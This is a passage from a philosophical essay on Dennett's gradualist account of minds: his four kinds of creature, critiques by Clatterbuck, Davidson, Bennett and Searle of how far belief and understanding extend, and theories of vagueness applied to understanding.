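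He also doubts that the creatures form a tower. Pavlov's kind of learning is very widespread, and even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, can do it. This learning does not work by trial and error, because the animal learns that one event predicts another whatever the animal itself does. So an important method that is not generate-and-test probably evolved between the first two floors. Above the Skinnerian floor the structure branches. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to sizes they have never seen. Stingrays and tortoises can imitate. Neither ability seems to require the other, and imitation does not seem to require an inner model, so learning from others is not limited to the top floor. It is safer to think of Dennett's creatures as four methods, and one animal may use several of them.

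### The four methods on one route

As an illustration, with assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, suppose a route passes five junctions, each with four branches. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible paths, and only one is safe all the way. We count the average number of wrong turns each kind of creature makes before one gets through.

- Each Darwinian creature is born with a complete path chosen at random. The first wrong turn kills it, and its successors gain nothing from how far it got. One in 1,024 gets through, so on average 1,023 die first.
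- A wrong turn gives a Skinnerian creature an immediate shock that does no lasting harm. It returns to the junction and never tries the same wrong branch again. At each junction it is equally likely to make zero, one, two or three mistakes, for an average of 1.5. Over five junctions that comes to 7.5.
- A Popperian creature has an inner map that correctly marks every branch as safe or unsafe. It searches the map in the same way, rejects 7.5 branches on average, and then walks the route without a mistake.
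- A Gregorian creature hears the correct directions from someone else, as five numbers. It makes no mistakes in the world or in its head. Whoever discovered the path made them earlier.

| Creature | Feedback or information | Average errors in the world | Average errors in its head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Death at the first wrong turn | 1,023, each by a different creature | 0 |
| Skinnerian | A shock at each wrong branch | 7.5, all by one creature | 0 |
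| Popperian | An accurate inner map | 0 | 7.5 |
| Gregorian | Correct directions from others | 0 | 0 |

Much of the fall from 1,023 errors to 7.5 comes from the feedback at each junction rather than from learning itself. If the Skinnerian creature felt a shock only at the end of the route, with no sign of which turn was wrong, it would have to try whole paths and would make 511.5 errors on average. Conversely, suppose a Darwinian creature that passes a junction has young before it dies at a later one, and the young inherit the turns that worked and guess the rest. The average number of deaths then falls to 15, three for each junction. Natural selection can often build on partial success like this, so the figure of 1,023 understates how efficient it usually is.

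The Popperian creature's result depends on the accuracy of its map. If the map marks the wrong branch as safe at one junction, the creature takes that branch first and then has to guess among the other three. It makes two errors there on average, while a creature with no map would make 1.5. The map also has to come from a source such as the deaths of ancestors or earlier exploration like that of the rats.

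Copied behavior can go out of date. Godfrey-Smith describes a model by Alan Rogers in which some animals learn by trial and error and others copy what is common around them. Copying takes less effort, so the copiers spread. But when the environment changes, copiers who mostly copy each other keep doing the wrong thing, and the learners recover. Once the two groups reach a balance, the population does no better on average than one made up entirely of learners. Gregorian creatures therefore gain most if some of them still check whether what they copy works.

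### Whether small changes can produce the jumps

The four methods show what a more capable creature could do, but not how one kind could evolve from another. The philosopher Clatterbuck (2018) challenges Dennett on this in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*. Darwin thought that human and animal minds work by the same few processes, chiefly the association of ideas, and differ in how strongly these operate. On his view, improving an ape's memory, lengthening its attention and speeding up its associations would be enough to give it a human mind. Clatterbuck replies that it is not obvious how "turning the knobs" on existing traits could produce behaviour as different as ours, or why, if it could, this has not happened in other species.

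Darwin's approach encouraged people to find human thoughts in animals everywhere. To counter this, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Dennett's similar rule is not to credit a creature with comprehension if competence would explain what it does. Clatterbuck points out that such rules depend on assumptions about what kinds of mind there are and how they evolved. Morgan believed in three distinct levels (instinct, intelligence and reason), so he could say which explanation was lower.

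But distinct levels make the transitions harder to explain. A single mutation would have to change an implausible amount to turn an intelligent animal into a reasoning one. If the transition took many changes, they all had to happen within about six million years, and the levels no longer look so distinct. It is also hard to say how much luck the transition required. Clatterbuck notes that in the last 15,000 years blue eyes arose only once in humans, while the ability to digest milk as an adult arose many times.

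Her sharpest question concerns the step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures. A Skinnerian creature tries something and is rewarded or punished by the consequences. A Popperian creature selects among its options before acting, so there are no consequences yet to do the selecting. Positing an inner judge who understands the options doesn't help, because that judge would already have the understanding that needs explaining. The route example avoids this problem by supplying a map with the safe branches already marked.

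In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) concedes that he had skimped on the transitions and calls his four creatures cartoons. He keeps gradualism and rejects giant leaps, but he also wants to mark plateaus, meaning major transitions that the small steps lead up to. He offers the Garcia effect as an intermediate case between the Skinnerian and Popperian plateaus. In an experiment of this type that he had described in *Kinds of Minds*, a rat eats an unfamiliar food, and the experimenter then injects it with a drug that makes it vomit. After only this one bad experience, the rat avoids anything that tastes and smells like that food.

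Dennett suggests that in the simplest Popperian creatures, each option immediately feels good or bad, and these feelings rank the options before the creature acts. This ranking doesn't require anything inside the creature to understand the options. The rat is easy to fool, since the food was harmless, and Dennett describes its reaction as a simple substitute for a better model. In *Comment on Spurrett*, Dennett (2018) also welcomes a neuroscience hypothesis that possible actions compete in the brain until one wins.

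This is a reasonable account of what does the selecting. The Garcia effect is less clearly a step towards an inner model. Nematodes also avoid food that has made them sick, and Godfrey-Smith suggests that this might be the same kind of learning as in Pavlov's dogs. The taste comes to predict feeling ill, and the worm already avoids whatever makes it feel ill. If the same is true of rats, the Garcia effect is an unusually fast association. The rats that learned the maze without a reward seem a better intermediate case, because they could use what they knew for a goal that did not exist when they learned it.

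The step to Gregorian creatures raises a chicken-and-egg problem. If only a creature that already comprehends can profit from words, words cannot explain how comprehension arose. Dennett replies that children use words well before they understand them, and that comprehension comes from practice with language. Clatterbuck gives an example that supports him: someone who barely knows what a hammer is can get two planks joined by saying the word to a carpenter. But she doubts that this extends to words for abstract relations, which seem useful only to someone who can already recognise those relations.

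### A gap between humans and other animals

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that human and animal minds differ in kind when it comes to higher-order relations. Being larger than something is a relation between two objects, while a higher-order relation holds between relations. For example, the pair AA goes with the pair BB, and not with CD, only because the letters within AA are the same as each other, as are the letters within BB. Penn and colleagues compare minds with a physical symbol system, the computer scientist Allen Newell's term for a system that stores symbols and recombines them according to rules. Such a system can represent that Ann chased Bob and use the same parts to represent that Bob chased Ann.

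Experiments on sameness are important evidence in this debate. Pigeons and baboons can learn to distinguish a display of sixteen identical pictures from one of sixteen different pictures. They do worse with fewer pictures, whereas most people need only two. This suggests the animals respond to how varied the display looks overall. Some chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can match AA with BB. Sceptics answer that both pairs look equally unvaried, so a chimpanzee could succeed without comparing one relation with another.

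Godfrey-Smith reports an experiment on a different ability, which is to see something happen and work out how to make it happen oneself. After seeing the wind shake fruit from a branch, a creature with this ability could realise that it might shake the branch itself. Researchers gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box that required a similar insight. The children found the new action, while the crows only repeated what had already brought them food. The result fits the idea of a gap, though a single test of one bird species cannot establish it.

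MindBlog's *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (2008) reports that most of the published commentaries on the paper vigorously opposed it, though some supported it. It mentions flexible relational abilities in dolphins and birds among the counter-evidence. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, points out that nobody yet knows which experiences prepare children for relational thought. Animals given the same preparation might do better, so their failures in the laboratory may partly reflect their upbringing.

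Suddendorf (2008) agrees that it is worth finding out which abilities are unique to humans, but thinks it premature to trace the difference to one trait. In his view, the gap looks so wide because our closest relatives, the other hominids, have all died out. If every dog between a chihuahua and a Great Dane in size disappeared, dogs would seem to come in two separate sizes, even though breeders had produced both by small steps. Likewise, a wide gap between living species does not show whether there was ever a sharp boundary among their ancestors. We cannot check by giving extinct hominids a matching test.

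The claim is also milder than it first sounds. *Darwin's mistake* locates the discontinuity in the degree to which humans and animals approximate a symbol system, so it allows that even we only approximate one. *Darwin's triumph*, the reply to critics by Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), promises in its subtitle to explain human uniqueness without a deus ex machina. One can therefore accept the gap they see among living animals and also accept Dennett's gradual history. The two sides disagree more seriously about language. Dennett attributes human comprehension mostly to words, whereas on the view Clatterbuck draws from Penn and colleagues, our ancestors must have been able to represent abstract relations before words could help them do so.

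### What comprehension adds

If comprehension is only more competence, we need to explain what distinguishes it from other competence. Suppose that at each junction on the five-junction route, poisonous gas fills the unsafe branches and a draught keeps the safe branch clear. Ana has memorised the five correct turns. Ben follows the draught. Carla also follows the draught, and knows that it makes the branch safe by carrying the gas away. All three walk the route without a mistake.

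If a rockfall closes the safe branch at the third junction and opens another, Ana walks into the gas and Ben does not. If somebody then leaves a fan at the mouth of an unsafe branch, Ben may follow its draught and die, while Carla can suspect that the draught is not clearing the tunnel. Comprehension makes a practical difference in unfamiliar cases because Carla understands the reason for the method and can tell when it no longer holds. The termites also have a good method, but only the biologist understands the reason for it. Clatterbuck distinguishes in the same way between acting in accordance with reasons and representing them.

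Further abilities are enough to explain the example, and Carla's understanding is also limited, since she may not know why the gas is poisonous. This supports Dennett's view that comprehension can grow piece by piece, at least as far as we can test it. The example also shows that "only" is misleading in "only more competence", because knowing why a method works is a very different ability from carrying it out, and often a more valuable one.

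Dennett's use of the contrast is not entirely consistent. Clatterbuck reads him as holding that genuine comprehension is uniquely human, but in his essay on Darwin and Turing, Dennett denies that there is any principled line above which true comprehension lies. His 2018 reply eases the tension by calling comprehension partial and variable even in humans, and by recommending that we assume animals lack human-level comprehension until there is evidence for it. This is a rule for handling evidence, so it is compatible with there being no line. But if we deny comprehension whenever competence is enough to explain the behaviour, we can overlook partial comprehension. For example, a rat that uses what it learned in an empty maze to reach new food already has a little of the comprehension that Ben has and Ana lacks.

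Thomas Nagel, reviewing Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* in 2017, objected mainly to its treatment of consciousness, arguing that describing what brains do from outside omits what experience is like from inside. Poole (2017), in *How nature created consciousness*, calls it a superb book about evolution and design but suggests that readers may find its account of how consciousness began "more scribble than spine". Neither criticism shows that Carla's grasp of the draught is more than a set of abilities. Nagel's objection would extend to comprehension only if understanding a reason required experience, so that a Carla who felt nothing would not understand the tunnels however well she explained them.

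*Mental Evolution* (2017), another review of the book, makes a criticism that may be harder for Dennett to answer. It says he uses his key concepts so liberally that it is sometimes difficult to pin down what his theory predicts. The criticism is about natural selection in culture, but it also applies to comprehension. If Dennett can add any ability a critic names to the list of competences after the fact, no observation could count against his claim that comprehension is made of them. The claim becomes testable only when someone says in advance which abilities are enough, for example that a creature understands a method if it can adapt the method to new cases and notice when it stops working.

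## Partial belief and partial understanding

If comprehension grows piece by piece, some creatures and machines must have only part of it. To explain what partial comprehension is, Dennett starts with belief. Understanding seems to depend on belief, since Carla could hardly understand that the draught clears the tunnel without believing that it does. If belief had a sharp boundary, understanding would probably have one too.

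### How to predict a thermostat

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we rely on the laws of physics and the thing's material, like a cook who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the thing works as its designer intended. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though not if somebody has pumped it full of liquid helium. The intentional stance is useful when we don't know the design or can't follow it. It has four steps:

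1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe. As a rule, credit it with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has put within reach. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion.
3. Work out what it ought to want. For a person, the list begins with things like survival, food and comfort.
4. Predict that it will do whatever serves those wants best, given those beliefs.

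Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C. The thermostat has a sensor in the room, so it ought to believe the room is too cold. It wants the room to be at 20 °C, because that is its setting, and it believes the boiler warms the room. We predict it will switch the boiler on, and it does.

This may seem too easy. Dennett points out that we could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. He excludes the lectern because we already knew what it would do and chose its beliefs to fit. In *Get Real* (1994), he adds that a single successful prediction counts for very little. A believer's behaviour has to be predictable "voluminously", meaning that the stance keeps yielding new predictions that are much more accurate than chance. By this standard, the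 thermostat has only a slightly better claim to belief than the lectern.

### Why not every interpretation is as good as another

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty for this view. An engineer does not need to talk about what a thermostat believes. Martians who were good enough at physics to predict us particle by particle would not need to talk about our beliefs either. We would then seem to be believers only for observers no cleverer than ourselves.

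Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a regularity in the world. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, without noticing that countless other movements, even another person's, would have had the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works doesn't depend on us.

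Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this more exact with a picture 90 dots wide and 10 high. Every row has ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black, and so on. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no answer. Sending the rule takes far fewer. If a computer flips some dots at random, the sender must also list the exceptions. By the standard formula of information theory, the exceptions take about 73 bits on average if 1 per cent of the dots are flipped and about 730 if a quarter are. If half are flipped, the exceptions take 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing and no pattern is left.

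Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. So the test has a yes-or-no answer, although how much shorter the description is comes in degrees.

Descriptions of people in terms of their beliefs also have exceptions, because people forget things, get tired and contradict themselves. But these descriptions save an enormous amount of work in predicting what people will do. We can easily predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but trying to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles would be hopeless. Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers claim to see in human affairs, but that nobody has got rich by betting on them.

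His other example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule switches the squares of a grid on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. Someone could in principle arrange trillions of squares into a computer that plays chess. Every square would be visible, and the rule would determine everything that happens. But an observer who realised that the squares were playing chess could predict much of what comes next by looking for a good move. Because this works without anything hidden in the grid, the example supports Dennett's claim that a pattern of belief can be real without being an extra ingredient.

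Dennett's realism has limits, however. He imagines that Brown and Jones have different interpretations of a woman called Ella, and that both interpretations predict her behaviour well. Brown's implies that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones's that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

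This is hard to accept in Ella's case, and it raises doubts about how real the patterns are. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds Dennett's commitment to realism unclear and proposes a stricter test. Under this test, a system really has a pattern if a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. Searle's word-processing wall would presumably fail.

### Adding to the thermostat

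An ordinary thermostat has no concept of heat or a boiler. If we connected the same mechanism to a float and a valve, it would control the water level in a tank. At most, it believes that some quantity is too low and that a certain action will raise it.

In *True Believers*, Dennett then improves the device step by step. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold they are. He adds some geography, so it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. Nobody could connect the final version to a water tank and expect it to work, because it would detect the change. At some stage it becomes natural to say that it has beliefs about heat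 and the particular room it is in, but Dennett says there is "no magic moment" at which it acquires them.

A series of small steps does not by itself show that belief comes in degrees, since small steps can lead to an abrupt change, as when water warms until it boils. Dennett also needs the claim that what a state is about depends on how closely the system fits its surroundings, because that fit seems to improve gradually. Anyone who thinks belief requires something else, such as consciousness, can accept every step and still deny that the last device in the series believes anything. The argument is therefore more useful for explaining how a belief could become more definite than for persuading someone who doubts that machines can have beliefs.

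### What "sorta" means

*True Believers* leaves little room for partial belief, because it counts anything the intentional stance predicts well as a believer in the fullest sense. Dennett offers a better tool in *Intuition Pumps* (2013), the "sorta" operator. We put "sorta" in front of a mental verb when something does part of what the verb implies.

A component "sorta" does a job if its work is good enough for the next level up to rely on. The XOR gate in the adding circuit sorta adds, since it gets three of the four one-digit binary sums right. A household robot sorta knows that the stove is hot if it keeps its gripper away. But we cannot infer from this that the robot would warn a toddler or that it faintly experiences heat.

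Dennett gives the example of a young girl who says, "Daddy is a doctor." We would naturally say that she believes it, but we can ask how much she has to know to do so. She may know that he makes sick people better, or only that he is not a baker. She probably doesn't know that a person can pretend to be a doctor or practise without a licence, and she may be vague about what makes someone a father. Her understanding of the sentence will grow for years, and any point we chose as the start of full understanding would seem arbitrary. Dennett concludes that she "sorta" believes it, meaning that she only partly understands what she says, though she may be completely certain that it is true.

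In one essay, Dennett calls a machine's parts "(sorta) intelligent". A Netspacing blog post about the essay objects that circuits are not sorta anything and are precisely what their designers made them to be. This is true of a circuit as a piece of electronics, but a component can do exactly what its designer intended and still do only part of what we mean by "add". The objection does show that "sorta" should qualify the description of the task, not the description of the hardware.

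### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel has a related account of what he calls in-between belief. In a 2010 paper, he imagines Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of term, the black students in her class seem less bright to her, and a clever remark surprises her more when it comes from one of them.

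On Schwitzgebel's account, to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways we associate with that belief. Juliet has some of these dispositions and lacks others, so neither "she believes in equality" nor "she doesn't believe in equality" is quite right. The best answer is to describe which dispositions she has, and once we have done so, there is nothing more to discover about whether she really believes it. Unlike Dennett's account, Schwitzgebel's includes what the person feels, so a robot that matched a believer's behaviour perfectly might still fall short of believing.

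In *Get Real*, Dennett takes a similar view of Pierre, a character the philosopher Saul Kripke invented. Pierre learns in France that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English, and says that London is not pretty, without realising that it is the same city as "Londres". Dennett thinks we know exactly what state Pierre is in and run into trouble only if we insist on listing his beliefs. He compares this to modifying a good radio tuner until it is either a very bad tuner or not a tuner at all. Electrical engineers aren't bothered by the question of which it is.

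These cases are good evidence that someone can be a borderline case of believing a particular thing, but much weaker evidence that anything can be a borderline believer, since Juliet, Pierre and the doctor's daughter all clearly have minds and plenty of ordinary beliefs. Someone who draws a sharp boundary between believers and everything else can say that all three are clearly believers. Dennett needs the thermostat example to support the lower end of the scale, and the three objections below mostly concern that end.

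### Whether one belief requires many others

Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s and 1980s that nothing can have just one belief, or just a few. If a dog chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up an oak, we say the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also believes that the oak is a tree, that trees grow, or that they need soil. No particular one of these beliefs is essential, but unless the dog has many beliefs of this kind, he sees no reason to say its belief is about a tree.

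Davidson also argued that a believer must have the idea of being wrong. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket and find the pocket empty, I may be surprised. He thought that this kind of surprise requires me to notice a difference between what I believed and what is true, and so to have the concept of a belief. He also thought that only creatures with language can have this concept. If he is right, neither the thermostat nor the dog has beliefs.

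A gradualist can accept the first part of the argument, because a network of beliefs can be larger or smaller. The dog knows that cats climb trees and that trees stay where they are, though it knows nothing about soil. Dennett's improved thermostat also gains its beliefs as a group. The second part is harder to accept, because having the idea of error sounds like an all-or-nothing condition. But a dog that finds no cat in the oak and tries the next tree has corrected a mistake, even if it has never had the thought "I was wrong". The condition also excludes too much. In the standard tests, children usually begin to recognise other people's false beliefs at about four, but it would be strange to conclude that a three-year-old who says her father is a doctor believes nothing.

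In a later essay, Davidson wrote that we can describe nature as mindless and can describe full-blown thought, but lack a way to describe what lies in between. This suggests that he and Dennett disagree less than they seem to. Dennett uses "sorta" to try to supply the missing vocabulary, though Davidson could fairly reply that it only qualifies the old words instead of providing new ones.

### Whether belief talk has to add something

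The philosopher Jonathan Bennett is sympathetic to Dennett but thinks he is too generous to thermostats. He argues that we should explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only if doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He calls this the unity condition. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, the chemical is enough to explain the behaviour. But another animal may look for food in many ways and in response to many different signs. The only thing these situations share may be that in each of them, or in situations much like them, the animal can do something that will bring it food. We then can't describe the pattern without mentioning getting food.

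The same rule helps us decide which thought to attribute. When a monkey calls, it may want its companions to climb trees, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is near. To support the second interpretation, we need cases where the call leads the other monkeys to do something besides climbing trees that makes sense when a leopard is near.

A count shows why an ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify as having a belief. Suppose a heating system can detect cold in three ways and respond in three ways, and any sign can lead to any response. A list that pairs each sign with each response has nine entries. A description in terms of belief needs only six, three saying that each sign indicates the room is too cold and three saying that each response is a way to warm it. With ten signs and ten responses, the list has 100 entries and the belief description has 20. An ordinary thermostat has one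 sign and one response, so the list has one entry and the belief description has two. An engineer who found a single switch that all the signals in the larger system pass through could also describe that system in six entries, but the switch would be a good candidate for the belief.

Dennett can accept most of this. He calls the thermostat a degenerate case, and the demand for voluminous prediction in *Get Real* serves much the same purpose as the unity condition, although he wrote that passage in reply to another critic, Mark Richard. Bennett agrees that belief talk can be more or less justified, but adds that for some things it may not be justified at all. I think he is right about the thermostat. Belief then has a lower limit, but I doubt that the limit is sharp in any interesting sense. In the count above, belief talk makes no difference with two signs and two responses, and first saves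 an entry with three signs and two responses. That point is exact, but it would move if we also counted the words needed to explain "too cold".

### Real and as-if intentionality

No amount of complexity would answer Searle's objection. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares three statements. If I say that I am thirsty, I describe a state that is really about water. If I say that a French sentence means "I am thirsty", the sentence is about thirst only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If I say that my lawn is thirsty, I am speaking figuratively. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, which Searle does not count as intentionality. He warns that if we ignore the difference, we will have to say that everything has a mind, since we can describe even water running downhill as trying to reach the bottom.

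Dennett answers with a coin-testing machine in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). The machine goes into a state, Q, when somebody inserts an American quarter. If it goes into Q for a metal slug, it has made a mistake. Then somebody moves the machine to Panama to sell drinks. The quarter-balboa used there was for a time physically the same as an American quarter. Q now indicates a quarter-balboa, and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. Q indicates a different coin because the new owners use the machine for a different job, although nothing inside it has changed.

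Searle could accept all of this, since he thinks a machine's states get their meaning from us. Dennett goes further and says the same is true of people. Natural selection built our brains for certain purposes, and our states have their meanings because of what they are for. If so, our intentionality is also derived, and a robot's could be as good as ours.

Bennett has a good reason to resist this step. People attributed beliefs to each other for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection, so it seems we can do this without assuming anything about how a creature came to exist. He agrees with Dennett that beliefs depend on how a creature relates to its surroundings, including how it would act in other situations. But he doesn't think the creature's intentionality must come from somebody else's purposes or from evolution. On this view, the coin-testing machine is a poor model for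 people because it does so little. Its owner can change what Q indicates by moving the machine, but a woman who moved to Panama would soon learn that she was handling different coins.

This is a better reply to Searle than the coin machine alone because it explains why a simple device depends so much on its users and why a more capable one might depend on them less. It doesn't refute the view that real intentionality requires consciousness, because it concerns what a system can do, not what it feels.

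### When "sorta" is informative

"The robot sorta understands kitchens" means only that it understands more than nothing and less than everything, so it is not an explanation. "Sorta" becomes informative when the speaker can say which abilities the robot has, which it lacks and what mistakes to expect. For example, someone might say that the doctor's daughter will deny that her father is a baker but will take anyone in a white coat for a doctor. We can test that prediction, and it could be false.

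Once we have such a list, we can drop the word "sorta" without losing much, just as we could drop "checks" when we described the AND gate, because the explanation is in the list. Until then, "sorta" is a useful placeholder because it discourages us from assuming that a system must have all of an ability or none of it. But it leaves open whether a complete list of abilities would be enough for understanding. Davidson and Searle would each say that something might still be missing.

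Usefulness alone is too low a standard. *Quote of the week*, a blog post about *Intuition Pumps*, takes "sorta true" to mean valid enough to be reliable and useful. In *True Believers*, Dennett recalls an electrician who said that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. This description helped him work out how to protect a water pump. But it adds nothing to the statement that current mostly follows the easiest path, and it would mislead anyone who expected the lightning to learn from being tricked.

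## Vague words for minds and the heap paradox

The idea that one week can never make the difference between not understanding and understanding leads to absurdity, though it seems plausible because the girl who says that her father is a doctor takes years to learn what a doctor is. The heap paradox, which historians usually credit to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC, shows the problem. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. So two grains are not a heap, nor are three, and eventually we have to say the same of a million.

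To run the argument on understanding, suppose we examine the girl once a week for 1,000 weeks, starting when she is a fertilised egg. This gives us 1,001 systems, numbered from 0 to 1,000, each a week's growth away from the last. System 1,000 is a woman of eighteen. If "understands" is short for "understands what a doctor is", the argument goes:

1. System 0 does not understand.
2. For every number n from 0 to 999, if system n does not understand, system n + 1 does not understand either.
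3. Therefore, system 1,000 does not understand.

Premise 2 stands for 1,000 steps, such as "if system 400 does not understand, system 401 does not". Each step seems true, but the conclusion is plainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the reasoning works equally well in reverse. If the woman understands, and losing a week's growth never seems to remove understanding, then the fertilised egg understands too.

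People use both versions when they argue about machines. Some reason forwards, saying that no added component could turn a machine that doesn't understand into one that does. Others reason backwards through simpler and simpler devices and attribute understanding even to a thermostat, because no step seems to remove it. Since the two versions have contradictory conclusions, neither side can rely on small steps alone.

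The paradox arises only if the change is gradual. If the girl grasped what a doctor is all at once, premise 2 would be false for the week when that happened. Whether people ever learn this suddenly is an empirical question.

### A proof that there are no mammals

Gustafsson (2023), in *Dennett’s prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument*, discusses an argument with a similar form. David Sanford published a version in 1975, and Dennett adapted it in *Freedom Evolves* (2003):

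1. Every mammal had a mother who was a mammal too.
2. Only finitely many mammals have ever lived.
3. But if there has been even one, premise 1 gives it a mother, a grandmother and so on without end, all of them mammals. This contradicts premise 2, so there have never been any mammals.

Mammals exist, so something is wrong with the argument. According to Gustafsson, the usual answer is to reject premise 1 because "mammal" is vague. Mammals descend from reptile-like animals through a long series of creatures that are hard to classify. Premise 1 fails even though nobody can point to a clear mammal whose mother was clearly not one. In *Infinity and vagueness*, Sanford (1975) holds that a general statement can fail to be true without having a clear counter-example, and that a finite series can lack a definite first member. He also considers whether there have been only finitely many hours but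 no first hour.

Cows are mammals and trilobites were not, even though there was no first mammal. Similarly, the girl can understand what a doctor is at eighteen even if we can't find the first week in which she understood it. A critic who says that "understanding" means nothing unless we can say where it starts is repeating the mistake in the Prime Mammal argument.

In a related case from linguistics, *Semantics and the Number of English Sentences* (1979) argues that the lack of a clear limit on sentence length is a tempting but bad reason for linguists to conclude that there are infinitely many English sentences, because the set of sentences may have a fuzzy edge. For example, "This is the cat that caught the rat" is an English sentence, and so is "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese." We can keep adding clauses, and there is no clear point at which the result stops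 being English.

The Prime Mammal works only against arguments that proceed by many small steps. Dennett used it against a well-known argument that nobody acts freely if the distant past and the laws of nature fix everything we do. Gustafsson objects that this argument moves from the distant past to the present in one step, so it isn't a heap argument and the Prime Mammal doesn't apply to it. Arguments about minds can be checked in the same way. Searle claims that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding, however many rules there are. He may be wrong, but his claim doesn't depend on a long series of tiny changes, so the Prime Mammal doesn't refute it.

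### A cut-off that nobody can find

The philosopher Crispin Wright calls a word tolerant if a tiny change never affects whether it applies. The paradox suggests that "understands" cannot be tolerant throughout the girl's series. Philosophers disagree about how tolerance fails.

According to the epistemic theory, or epistemicism, premise 2 is false because it fails at one exact point in the series. Perhaps, when the girl is nearly three, system 186 does not understand what a doctor is and system 187 does. Every statement about the series is either true or false, and ordinary logic needs no changes.

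Timothy Williamson, one of the theory's main defenders, argues that a word's meaning, including its cut-off, depends on all the ways people are disposed to use it. We can't find the cut-off because nobody could survey all those dispositions, and nobody knows the rule that leads from them to a cut-off. Suppose a psychologist correctly says that system 186 does not understand. She would probably have said the same about system 187, which does, so she is right by luck and does not know that 186 doesn't understand. She can know whether a system understands only if it is far enough from the cut-off to leave a margin for error.

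The Stanford Encyclopedia says that even supporters admit the theory is intuitively implausible. Anyone who accepts it must also accept that both the boundary and the rule that sets it are unknowable, since we could recognise the right rule only by checking that it gave the right boundaries. Dennett rejects hidden boundaries of this kind for species. In a passage from *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that Philosophy News quotes, he says there are "no secret facts" that would show which of several competing classifications is right.

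Even if epistemicism is true, it does little to support the view that minds differ sharply from everything else. It gives "understands" a cut-off in the same way as "bald" and "heap", and that cut-off would move if people used the word slightly differently. Descartes wanted a line that marked the presence of a thinking substance, but on the epistemic theory the girl need not gain any special ingredient in week 187, or change more in that week than in the week before.

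### Truth on every acceptable sharpening

Supervaluationists think that nobody has decided exactly where "understands" begins to apply, so there is no cut-off to discover. We could sharpen the word by choosing one, as long as we respected the clear cases. Suppose any choice from system 100 to system 400 would be acceptable, which covers ages from about fourteen months to nearly seven years. On this view, a statement is true if it is true on all 301 sharpenings, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

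"System 50 does not understand" and "system 600 understands" are therefore both true. "System 200 understands" is neither true nor false, because it is true if we put the cut-off at 200 or earlier and false if we put it later. But "system 200 either understands or does not" is true, because it holds wherever we put the cut-off.

Premise 2 comes out false, because every sharpening has a cut-off somewhere. However, none of its 1,000 steps is false. The step from system 199 to system 200, for example, fails on the one sharpening that puts the cut-off at exactly 200 and holds on the other 300, so it is neither true nor false. The same goes for 300 other steps, and the remaining 699 are true. This helps explain why premise 2 is so attractive, since we look for a false step and never find one.

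Supervaluationists must say that there is a first system that understands, although it is not true of any particular system that it is the first. This sounds odd, but they reply that there would be a sharp boundary only if some particular system had that status. Similarly, a family can promise to adopt one of three puppies before choosing which, so there is no particular puppy that they have promised to take.

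The theory implies that a question about a mind can lack an answer even when we know everything about the system. The three-year-old can say that doctors make people better but cannot say how a doctor differs from a nurse. Her abilities may be definite even though it is unsettled whether our word covers a child like her.

If system 100 is an acceptable place for the cut-off and system 99 is not, we seem to have replaced one sharp boundary with two, one at each end of the borderline region. Philosophers call this the problem of higher-order vagueness. Supervaluationists usually answer that "acceptable" is vague too, but that makes it less clear that they have explained vagueness in more precise terms.

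### Degrees of truth

A third approach treats truth as a matter of degree, from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). Suppose, for simplicity, that the truth of "system n does not understand" falls by 0.001 each week. Its value is then 1 for the egg, 0.999 for system 1, 0.5 for system 500 and 0 for the woman.

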